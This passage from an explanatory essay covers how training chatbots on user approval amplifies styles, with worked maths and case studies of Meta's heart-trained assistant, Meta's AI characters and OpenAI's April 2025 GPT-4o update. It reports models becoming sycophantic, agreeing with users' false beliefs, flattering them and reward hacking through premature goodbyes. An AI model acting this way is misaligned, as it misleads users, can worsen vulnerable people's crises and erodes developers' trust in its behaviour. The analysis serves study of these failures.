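| 5 | 3 | 19 | 78 | 0.87 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

A style gains share as long as its exp(*r*) is above the current average. Warm replies gain share at first, when most other replies are plain, but start to lose it in the third round because effusive replies have raised the average. The amplified style therefore includes warmth only in the first two rounds, when warm replies are more common among the picks than among all replies.

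The change is slower with fewer options. If users pick from two replies, the effusive share rises from 10 to 13.5 percent in the first round. With four replies, it rises to 16.2 percent, and the first-round figure approaches 19.9 percent as *K* grows. No output's probability can grow more than *K*-fold in one round, even if users always pick it when they see it.

### Why the reward rises and the variety disappears

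How fast the reward rises depends on how much it varies across replies. If every reply were equally popular, picking would change nothing. For large *K*, the formula for the tilt implies that each round increases the average of exp(*r*) by the variance of exp(*r*) divided by its average. In the example, the variance is 0.287 and the average is 1.37, so the average rises by 0.21 to 1.58.

Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that, for any *K* of at least 2, the increase is at least (*K* − 1)/*K* times the variance of exp(*r*), divided by the highest value that exp(*r*) can take. For large *K*, this guarantees an increase of at least 0.11 in the example's first round, about half of the actual increase. Because the reward has a maximum, the average can't keep rising by a substantial amount forever, so the variance must eventually shrink to zero. The variance can grow first, as the table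 shows, because a rare favorite adds variance as it becomes common.

The theorem is about exp(*r*), but a similar rule holds for the reward itself. If the tilt increases gradually, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance. In the first round of the example, the variance goes from 0.113 to 0.145 and the average reward rises by 0.13.

The variance of the reward disappears, but the outputs may still vary. Ferbach and colleagues show that if some outputs have the maximum reward from the start, the model ends up producing only those outputs, in their original proportions. For example, if users like all effusive replies equally, the model will still produce many different effusive replies.

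The researchers tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In one test, the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a picture showed an airplane, and after ten rounds nearly all the pictures were airplanes. In another, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top guess. This reward wasn't designed to favor any class, but the classes' shares of the pictures still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A style could spread among chatbot replies in the same way if it merely tends to accompany something users like.

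### The same result as reward training

The tilts accumulate from round to round. After *t* rounds, an output's probability is proportional to

*p*₀(*x*) exp(*t* × *r*(*x*))

where *p*₀ is the original model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to a formula of the same kind. Let β be the weight of the penalty, and suppose the developer wants the output distribution *q* with the highest value of

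average reward under *q* − β × KL(*q*, *p*₀)

Let *q*\* be the distribution proportional to *p*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β). Substituting *q*\* into the KL divergence formula shows that the goal equals a constant minus β × KL(*q*, *q*\*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice of *q* is *q*\*. In the first section's lower-case example, the formula for *q*\* gives *e*/(1 + *e*), or about 73 percent, the same best point found there.

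The two results are identical when β = 1/*t*. Ten rounds of picking and retraining therefore have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 0.1, provided that *K* is large and both kinds of training work perfectly. Ferbach and colleagues call this connection surprising, since in retraining the developer only fits the model to examples and never sees a reward.

In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses the KL weight and can increase it if the model drifts too far. With repeated retraining, the number of rounds also affects how far the model drifts, but nobody may have chosen that number. This matters most for the third route, where different companies may each train on web data that contains earlier models' most popular outputs.

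### Adding back original data

The web also contains plenty of text that no model wrote, and developers can reuse old data. If half of each round's training data in the example comes from the original mix of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and half from users' picks, the shares settle near 43 percent plain, 30 percent warm and 27 percent effusive, instead of approaching 100 percent effusive.

Half the training data is original data, and 60 percent of that half is plain replies, so plain replies can never fall below 30 percent of the total. Effusive replies stop growing at about 27 percent of the total. At that point, they make up about 45 percent of the picks and 10 percent of the original data, so combining the two in equal parts gives about 27 percent again.

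Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derive a formula for this end point when users' tastes stay fixed and *K* is large. If original data made up a tenth of each round's training data, the formula predicts that effusive replies would settle near 83 percent. A little original data therefore prevents a complete takeover, but effusive replies can still make up a large majority.

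The general guarantees are weaker than the example suggests. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the original data, measured by KL divergence, but only when picks make up less than 1/*K* of the training data, or a quarter if users choose from four outputs. Wei and colleagues prove that the model always converges to a single mix, but only when the share of picks is even smaller, below 4 percent if rewards span the same range as in the example. Calculating the example round by round shows that it settles at the same mix whether it starts from the original shares or from all effusive replies, but the proofs don't establish this for other cases.

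In the CIFAR-10 experiment that used the classifier's confidence as the reward, Ferbach and colleagues also tried training on a mix of one third picked outputs and two thirds real pictures. The classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose, then levelled off.

### How a rare style can win

Effusive replies come to dominate in the example even though they start as the rarest style. Under the conformist formula from the previous section, a form with a 10 percent share would shrink further against a 90 percent majority. The tilt has no such majority effect because a style's growth factor depends on its reward relative to the average.

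Being rare at the start only delays the outcome, because each round multiplies the ratio of effusive to plain replies by *e*. If one reply in 10,000 were effusive and the rest plain, the two styles would be equally common after about nine rounds.

This assumes that training includes every output in exactly the right proportion, but real training uses a limited number of picks. If each round used 2,500 picks, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, a style with a share of one in 10,000 would be missing from the first round's picks about half the time. A model that exactly matched picks lacking the style would never generate it again, so users could never reward it. Very rare styles can therefore disappear by chance before approval makes them common.

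### When raters like what is familiar

Reward can depend on frequency. People often prefer things they have seen before or can process easily, and raters may do the same with text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and argues that it helps explain why models' outputs become less varied after training on human preferences.

They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under the original model, and split the reward into two parts:

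*r*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + α log *p*₀(*x*)

Here *u* is the answer's true usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (The full formula also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer wins.) Putting this reward into the solution for reinforcement learning makes the probability of an answer proportional to

*p*₀(*x*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*u*(*x*)/β)

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, which increases the lead of answers that were already probable. Suppose three equally useful answers have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and α equals β. The exponent is then 2. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives 78, 20 and 2 percent, so the most common answer gains because it is common, as it does with conformity.

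If the answers also differ in usefulness, the more common answer extends its lead when α times the logarithm of their probability ratio is greater than the rarer answer's advantage in usefulness. For probabilities of 60 and 10 percent, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.79. If the rarer answer is more useful by 1, the common answer extends its lead only if α is above 0.56. With a weaker bias, the rarer answer still gains on the common one, but more slowly than it would with no bias.

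The formula applies to individual answers, so a common *style* doesn't always gain share. A model might, for example, have 600 different plain replies and 300 different warm ones, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, and ten stock effusive replies, each with a probability of 1 percent. The styles again have shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent. An exponent of 2 raises the effusive share to 53 percent and lowers the plain share to 32 percent, because each effusive reply is ten times as probable as any plain one. Typicality bias therefore favors stock phrases, even when they belong to an uncommon style.

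To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, and checked whether people rated the more typical answer as more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* reports estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which of two language models measured typicality. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

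This is good evidence that raters tend to prefer answers with more predictable wording, but it doesn't show that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can still differ in grammar or clarity, and a garbled answer is both less probable and less helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text generated by a model is often defective.

The estimates of α also can't be put directly into the formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average corresponds to about 0.003 on the whole answer. With a KL weight of 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.03, rather than the 6.7 that 0.57 would give. The evidence supports the direction of the effect, but the sharpening could be much weaker than one would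 expect from the reported numbers.

A second test checked whether language models without any preference training gave a higher probability to the answers that raters preferred. The paper says they did so 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but its chart shows a range from 1.6 to 11.7 points. One of the four datasets contained ratings by GPT-4 instead of people, so the results don't reflect only human preferences.

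AI judges may have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that AI judges seem to prefer their own writing because they prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may also favor the styles of language models whose outputs appear often in their training data.

### When approval spreads agreement

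Shapira and colleagues examined which features of a model's answers become more common when a developer trains it on a reward. Their main example is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Their condition applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks:

change in share = *s*(1 − *s*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *Z*

Here *s* is the share of answers that have the feature before training. *M*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/β) for answers with the feature, *M*₀ is the average for those without it, and *Z* is the average for all answers. The feature spreads if *M*₁ is greater than *M*₀.

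Say a user is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees in 20 percent of its answers. If agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting the user earns 0.5, and the KL weight is 1, the share of agreeing answers rises to 29 percent. If the model had agreed only 1 percent of the time, the share would have risen to 1.6 percent. The same reward therefore has little effect where the model already gives the right answer almost every time.

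When training is weak, meaning that the KL weight is high, agreement spreads if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When training is stronger, a few exceptionally popular answers can matter more than the average. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers earns a reward of 3 and the rest earn 0, for an average of 0.3, while every correction earns 0.5. If 20 percent of answers agree before training, that share falls slightly to 19.7 percent with a KL weight of 5, but rises to 31 percent with a KL weight of 1.

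The usual model infers rewards from people's comparisons. It sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. Raters can therefore choose agreeing answers more often than not without giving them a higher average reward. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine of ten equally common kinds of comparison, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. The agreeing answer wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative because the strong preference against it in the tenth kind outweighs the mild preference for it in the others.

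Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using factual questions in which the user expressed or insisted on a wrong view. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, half with instructions to agree with the user and half with instructions to correct the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

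The researchers then had a model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less common on the others. Because the researchers had measured the gaps on a different model's answers, the result shows that a gap can carry over from one model's answers to another's. Apart from that, the result is close to what one would expect by definition, since picking high scores should produce more of whatever scores highly.

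The model was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it. This could happen even if the reward favored correction on most prompts, because the overall change also depends on the size of each reward gap and how uncertain the model was to begin with.

Shapira and colleagues suggest the problem may be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone who believes Sydney is Australia's capital may give a thumbs-up to an answer that says so, whereas an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. They don't test this conjecture, but it would apply to most thumbs-up clicks in chatbots.

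The paper also derives the smallest correction that would keep training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user. In the example where agreeing earns 1 and correcting earns 0.5, the penalty would be 0.5. Applying it requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief.

### Fixed tastes, perfect training and a single audience

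The result that one style takes over depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that rewards stay the same from round to round. Users may tire of effusive replies once they see them everywhere, or come to expect them. An AI judge's preferences may be more stable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that further training made models' writing more predictable but hardly changed how much they favored predictable writing as judges.

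The theory also assumes that the model matches the picks exactly. Real training uses limited data and changes weights that affect many kinds of answers at once. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model can be more or less varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. These errors could speed up or slow the loss of variety, and the theory doesn't predict which.

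The theory by Ferbach and colleagues also assumes that everyone has the same taste. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. In their model, some picks follow one taste and the rest follow another. They prove that both favored styles can survive indefinitely without any original data, if the tastes are different enough and neither accounts for too small a share of the picks.

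Suppose 40 percent of users prefer plain replies and 60 percent prefer effusive ones, and each group gives its favorite style a reward of 1 and the other 0. For large *K*, Falahati and colleagues' update formula leads to a stable mix with 28 percent plain replies, so the minority's style survives but falls below its share of users. If fewer than about 27 percent of users preferred plain replies, the style would disappear. Stronger preferences protect a minority's style better. With a reward of 3 instead of 1, the plain share would settle near 39 percent, and the style would survive as long as at least 5 percent of users preferred it.

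Falahati and colleagues tested this on text with GPT-2, a small, older language model. They retrained it repeatedly on picks that favored one of two target lengths. The further apart the targets were, the more variety in length the model's outputs kept, instead of converging on a compromise length.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments were less reassuring for minority tastes. The pictures remained varied when two tastes each decided half the picks, but variety almost disappeared when the split was 70 to 30, with a class entropy of 0.036. Entropy is zero if all pictures belong to one class, and a 70–30 mix of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. The taste that decided 30 percent of the picks therefore had almost no lasting effect on what the model produced.

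## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' reactions

According to the mathematics, a model trained on approval will produce more and more of what earns approval unless something limits it. Meta and OpenAI have both trained models on real users' reactions. Meta rewarded its general assistant for getting hearts, and gave thumbs-up clicks a smaller role in training the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew that version within days.

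### Hearts for Meta's assistant

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when Meta trained a model to earn these hearts. About 0.1 percent of messages get one. Hearts are most common when people are bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or writing something personal, and users often give them to end a conversation warmly.

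The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. When a user's heart ratio on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8 percent higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5 percent. This doesn't show that getting users to give more hearts would make them stay, because people who enjoy a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to come back.

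The team used hearts to train a reward model on a million replies. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10 percent so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85 percent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests.

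The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model from the same starting point. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it toward the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Two other reward models, based on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). Only the weight on hearts differed between versions. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

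| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts | Replies with "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% | +1% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% | −2% |

A gain of 28 percent means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The researchers calculated that the true gain is between 19 and 37 percent for the aggressive version and between 1 and 19 percent for the moderate one. But they treated every prompt as independent, even though one user can give many hearts. The real ranges are therefore wider, and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

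Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 and 16 percent. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. If differences in score are log-odds of annotators' preferences, as in the usual model, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators choose the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time, and a drop of 0.07 means they choose it about 52 percent of the time. Users would probably notice the larger difference only over many conversations.

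The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. A sentiment classifier also rated the replies as more positive. When a user said thank you, the baseline wished them a wonderful day, while a reply that scored higher wished them a blessed day "filled with joy, love, and positivity". Length hardly changed, probably because the team had made sure that the reward model did not score longer replies much higher. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

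The model also started saying goodbye too early. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the higher-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to people who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were only twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Fine-tuning once on only the replies with hearts would therefore have raised the share of "bye" messages from 0.72 to about 1.4 percent. A second round on the new model's outputs would have doubled it again, to about 2.9 percent. The aggressive version's share was almost exactly that high.

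Han and colleagues saw reward hacking only in the aggressive version, where repetitive goodbyes made the problem obvious to someone reading the transcripts. But by their count, the moderate version, trained with a lower weight, had already moved more than 60 percent of the way from the baseline's rate of "bye" to the aggressive version's.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta also lets people create and share AI characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after. For each new version, the team collected recent conversations, had annotators compare possible replies, updated the reward models and trained the chatbot again. They then tested most versions on users for a week.

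The main reward came from the annotators' comparisons. Users' reactions were secondary, so changes in the characters' style can't be attributed only to what users liked.

The share of the chatbot's replies with a positive tone rose from 47.3 percent in version 1 to 55.6 percent in version 7 and 63.0 percent in version 8, which followed three weeks after the launch. More than half of that increase came before the launch, when the team relied mainly on annotators and had run only small tests with the public. Annotators, or the developers' own choices, can evidently make a chatbot more cheerful without reactions from millions of users.

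The evidence on emoji is contradictory. Nie and colleagues write that emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 and that they brought it down again by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data. But their appendix reports emoji in 27.8 percent of version 1's replies, 15.9 percent of version 11's and 16.7 percent of version 12's. They give no figures for later versions. The characters may have used more emoji in other conversations, but the published numbers don't establish a lasting rise.

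The chatbots developed stock phrases. "OMG" appeared in 4.14 percent of replies, "LOL" in 3.3 percent and "mind blown" in 3.2 percent. The team wrote a program that removed such phrases from the fine-tuning examples and from the conversations used as prompts. This cut repetitive phrases by 60 percent in live use.

They cleaned the prompts because a model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far. In one experiment, they removed all emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emoji couldn't be rewarded directly. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had picked up emoji use from earlier turns and amplified it. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to excited wording, with emoji increasing alongside it. Either way, a feature can spread through training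 without being directly rewarded.

### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a new version, the team calculated its win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the new version's replies above the previous version's, separately for conversations from the public and from internal testers. In the live tests, they measured engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth, which reflects how much people used them if they used them at all.

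| Version | Win rate, public (%) | Win rate, internal (%) | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5 | +18.2 |
| 12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.05 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1 | +19.4 |
| 14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

Version 12 had the best win rate on public conversations but the worst results with users. Nie and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which training pushes a model toward replies that get high but unreliable scores from the reward model. Their reward models did become outdated quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in only 51.3 percent of comparisons from live chats in the December batch, barely better than chance.

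After this failure, the team decided that win rates should stay below 65 percent, and ideally near 60. They write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 percent on public conversations and the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65 percent and did well. Version 12 differed from the others in having a 27-point gap between its two win rates, so a large gap looks like a better warning sign than a high win rate alone. Neither rule is well tested, because there was only one clear failure to learn from.

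Some of the gains in engagement came from image generation rather than from how the characters wrote. Version 9 introduced this feature, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7 percent in a live test, about as much as version 9 gained in total.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

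The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to OpenAI's existing rewards. The company said the combined changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. But the same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison of versions with and without the thumbs reward. The evidence that reactions caused the change is therefore weaker than in Meta's test of hearts, where the versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

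OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Four employees told them that users preferred the responses of the winning version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

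These tests could hardly have revealed the problem, because they measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between two answers, and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers are no better. People may also enjoy a single compliment but tire of getting one in every answer. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

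Some staff had doubts before the release, but OpenAI went with the results from users. OpenAI says expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to HH's over-the-top validation and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

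Complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, 27 April, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours.

That previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the version OpenAI had just restored. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

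OpenAI added the thumbs signal in April, so it can't explain the flattery in March. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a broader shift toward users' feedback. According to the fuller text that Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

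Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on users' choices were little better at science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer.

The harm may have gone well beyond annoyance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. An update that lasted a few days can't explain most of these cases, and OpenAI and some experts consider it unclear how far chatbots cause such crises. Some doctors think a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear can make a crisis worse.

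### What reactions leave out

Nie and colleagues considered rewarding the characters directly for five kinds of user behavior, including thumbs-up clicks, hearts and continuing the conversation within ten minutes. They decided against it after finding four biases in the thumbs-up data:

- People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and wait for the final answer, so the reward model preferred wordy answers to asking what the user meant.
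- People often click at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the reward model favored pleasantries and flattery.
- The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could score the type of conversation instead of the reply.
- The reward model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

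The first two biases fit the results of training on heart reactions, where the model asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. They are the most harmful in reinforcement learning because they affect which answer to a given prompt scores highest.

A bonus for every answer in a romantic role-play makes no difference when those answers are compared only with each other, but it matters if an answer can make the conversation seem more romantic than it was, or if developers compare scores across different prompts. Nie and colleagues had a similar problem with their annotator-based reward model. When they selected difficult prompts by taking those with the lowest average scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations.

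Meta's work on hearts also showed that people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to compensate. Their reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Users can't penalize an error they don't notice, so thumbs-up clicks probably have the same weakness.

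Hearts also come from an unrepresentative set of conversations. The reward model counts every reply without a heart as a negative example, including the many that users liked but didn't mark. Hearts from people chatting for companionship can then influence how the model answers someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

Han and colleagues tested whether clicks on individual answers can replace direct comparisons. They took a public dataset of people's choices between two answers, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels predicted people's choices only 3 percent less accurately than one trained on the pairs. This suggests that labelling answers separately needn't be a serious problem in itself. But the labels still came from people who had compared two answers, so they had none of the biases that arise when users decide whether and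 when to react.

### What held the models back

| | Hearts for Meta AI | Meta's characters | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction used | Hearts | Thumbs-up, and whether the user kept chatting | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down |
| Role in training | One of three rewards | Helped select examples for fine-tuning | Extra reward alongside a stronger one |
| Main change in style | More cheerful, more goodbyes | Mixed, and mostly not traceable to users | More flattery and agreement |
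| How far it went | "Bye" in 2.8 percent of replies | One version lost engagement | Reached ChatGPT's users for several days |
| What limited it | Comparing different weights | Live tests, then limits on scores | Complaints after release |

People also reply to answers they dislike, so continuing a conversation isn't amplification. Nie and colleagues used the thumbs-up and continuation scores to help rank candidate replies, then fine-tuned the chatbot on the highest-ranked ones. This still makes the characters' replies more like those that users are likely to reward. But the scores affect only one stage of training, and this method can't keep adjusting the replies to exploit a flaw in the reward model, as reinforcement learning can.

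The same team also tried to keep the annotator-based reward from depending on superficial features. They removed comparisons in which the two answers differed too much in length or number of emoji. They also tracked phrases such as "I feel like" in chosen and rejected answers, and checked after each stage of training whether any had become more common. These checks catch only features that someone has thought to count, and OpenAI had no measure of flattery that could have stopped the April release.

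For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding the assistant for hearts only when its answer also scores highly for helpfulness. In their experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score the answers that were rewarded for hearts. Requiring both should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage one in reply to "hello".

OpenAI changed its release process, promising to treat personality and behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on measuring long-term usefulness rather than only whether people liked an answer in the moment. Yet the company still paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. HH had done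 well on daily returns, so that measure could have favored the same kind of model again. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, released that month, also described significant advances in minimizing sycophancy.

OpenAI kept using user signals. Schechner and colleagues report that in December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave a top position on LM Arena as an example of the goal. They write that Altman believed OpenAI had fixed the worst problems and could now benefit from the approach, which had greatly increased use of ChatGPT. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful and that it balanced them with expert review and testing, but it gave no figures for the signals' weight.

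Meta's researchers were more cautious about using such signals in reinforcement learning. As of March 2026, Nie and colleagues considered it an open question how to do so effectively.

### A style users like, or reward hacking?

The assistant trained on hearts clearly moved toward the amplified style. Cheerfulness and goodbyes were both more common in replies with hearts, and both became more common in the model's output. The increase in goodbyes was also reward hacking, because hearts were supposed to measure satisfaction and a goodbye in the middle of a conversation doesn't satisfy users.

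Comparing users' actual reactions with the reward model's predictions can help show how much of the change was reward hacking. For the assistant, the average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18 percent in the moderate version and 33 percent in the aggressive one. Actual hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 percent, which is less than predicted but within the margin of error. Since users did give more hearts, the change was not merely reward hacking. Version 12 of the characters failed a similar check because its scores rose but engagement did not, so its results are weak evidence about users' tastes.

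The goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts. If replies with "bye" remained twice as likely as others to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would increase hearts by only about 2 percent, compared with the 28 percent that Han and colleagues observed. The warmer tone is a more likely explanation for much of the rest, although the researchers didn't test it separately.

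They could do so by changing one feature at a time. If they randomly added a goodbye to some replies and left it out of otherwise identical ones, they could compare the hearts each group received to see whether users like the goodbye or merely tend to give hearts at the end of a chat. The same test would work for exclamation marks or compliments. Checking where a feature appears would also help. Someone who picks up a group's friendly way of signing off still uses it at the end of a conversation, whereas the aggressive version used it in response to gibberish.

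Neither test would have resolved the GPT-4o case, because people may really have liked the flattery when they clicked. They might not still want it after a month, or if they knew the praise was undeserved. Developers could find out by randomly giving people one of two styles for several weeks, then asking which they would keep and checking whether the advice they received was sound.

The reaction when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o suggests that users would disagree. OpenAI described the new model as "less effusively agreeable", and many people complained that it was cold. One user described GPT-4o as a friend and companion, and Altman brought it back for paying users. VentureBeat reported on a website where people could compare answers from the two models without knowing which was which. Among those who posted their results, a slight majority preferred GPT-5, but many chose GPT-4o. Because the comparison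 was blind, their preference can't have been only attachment to a familiar name. The participants had volunteered, though, so the split is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users as a whole.

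## Copying and producing in model training: which narrows style more?

On Bluesky, reposting was more consistently associated with linguistic convergence than writing one's own posts was. However, laboratory studies provide no evidence that people learn a style better by reposting than by reading.

In model training, supervised fine-tuning is roughly like copying, because developers supply the text, and reinforcement learning is roughly like writing, because the model produces it. If the human pattern held for models, fine-tuning would narrow a model's style more than reinforcement learning does. Most experiments measure this indirectly, by how varied a model's outputs are.

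### One update of each kind

The earlier chatbot's replies are 60 percent plain, 30 percent warm and 10 percent effusive. In a simplified model, each kind of reply has a number called a logit, which training changes, and the probability of that kind is proportional to *e* raised to its logit.

When a developer fine-tunes the model on one effusive reply with a step size of 1, the gradient step raises the effusive logit by one minus its probability, or 0.9. It lowers the other two logits by their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3. The step raises the supplied reply's logit more when the model considered that reply less probable.

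In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for replies it generates. Suppose it generates three plain replies and one warm one. Each plain reply earns 0 and the warm reply earns 0.5, while an effusive reply would have earned 1. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reply's reward with the group average, here 0.125. In simplified form, each reply changes the logit for its style by a quarter of the difference between its reward and that average. The plain logit falls by a total of 0.094 and the warm logit rises by 0.094. The effusive logit stays the same because the model generated no effusive reply.

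| Reply | Before (%) | After fine-tuning on one effusive reply (%) | After reinforcement learning on three plain and one warm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 41.3 | 56.0 |
| Warm | 30 | 27.9 | 33.8 |
| Effusive | 10 | 30.8 | 10.2 |

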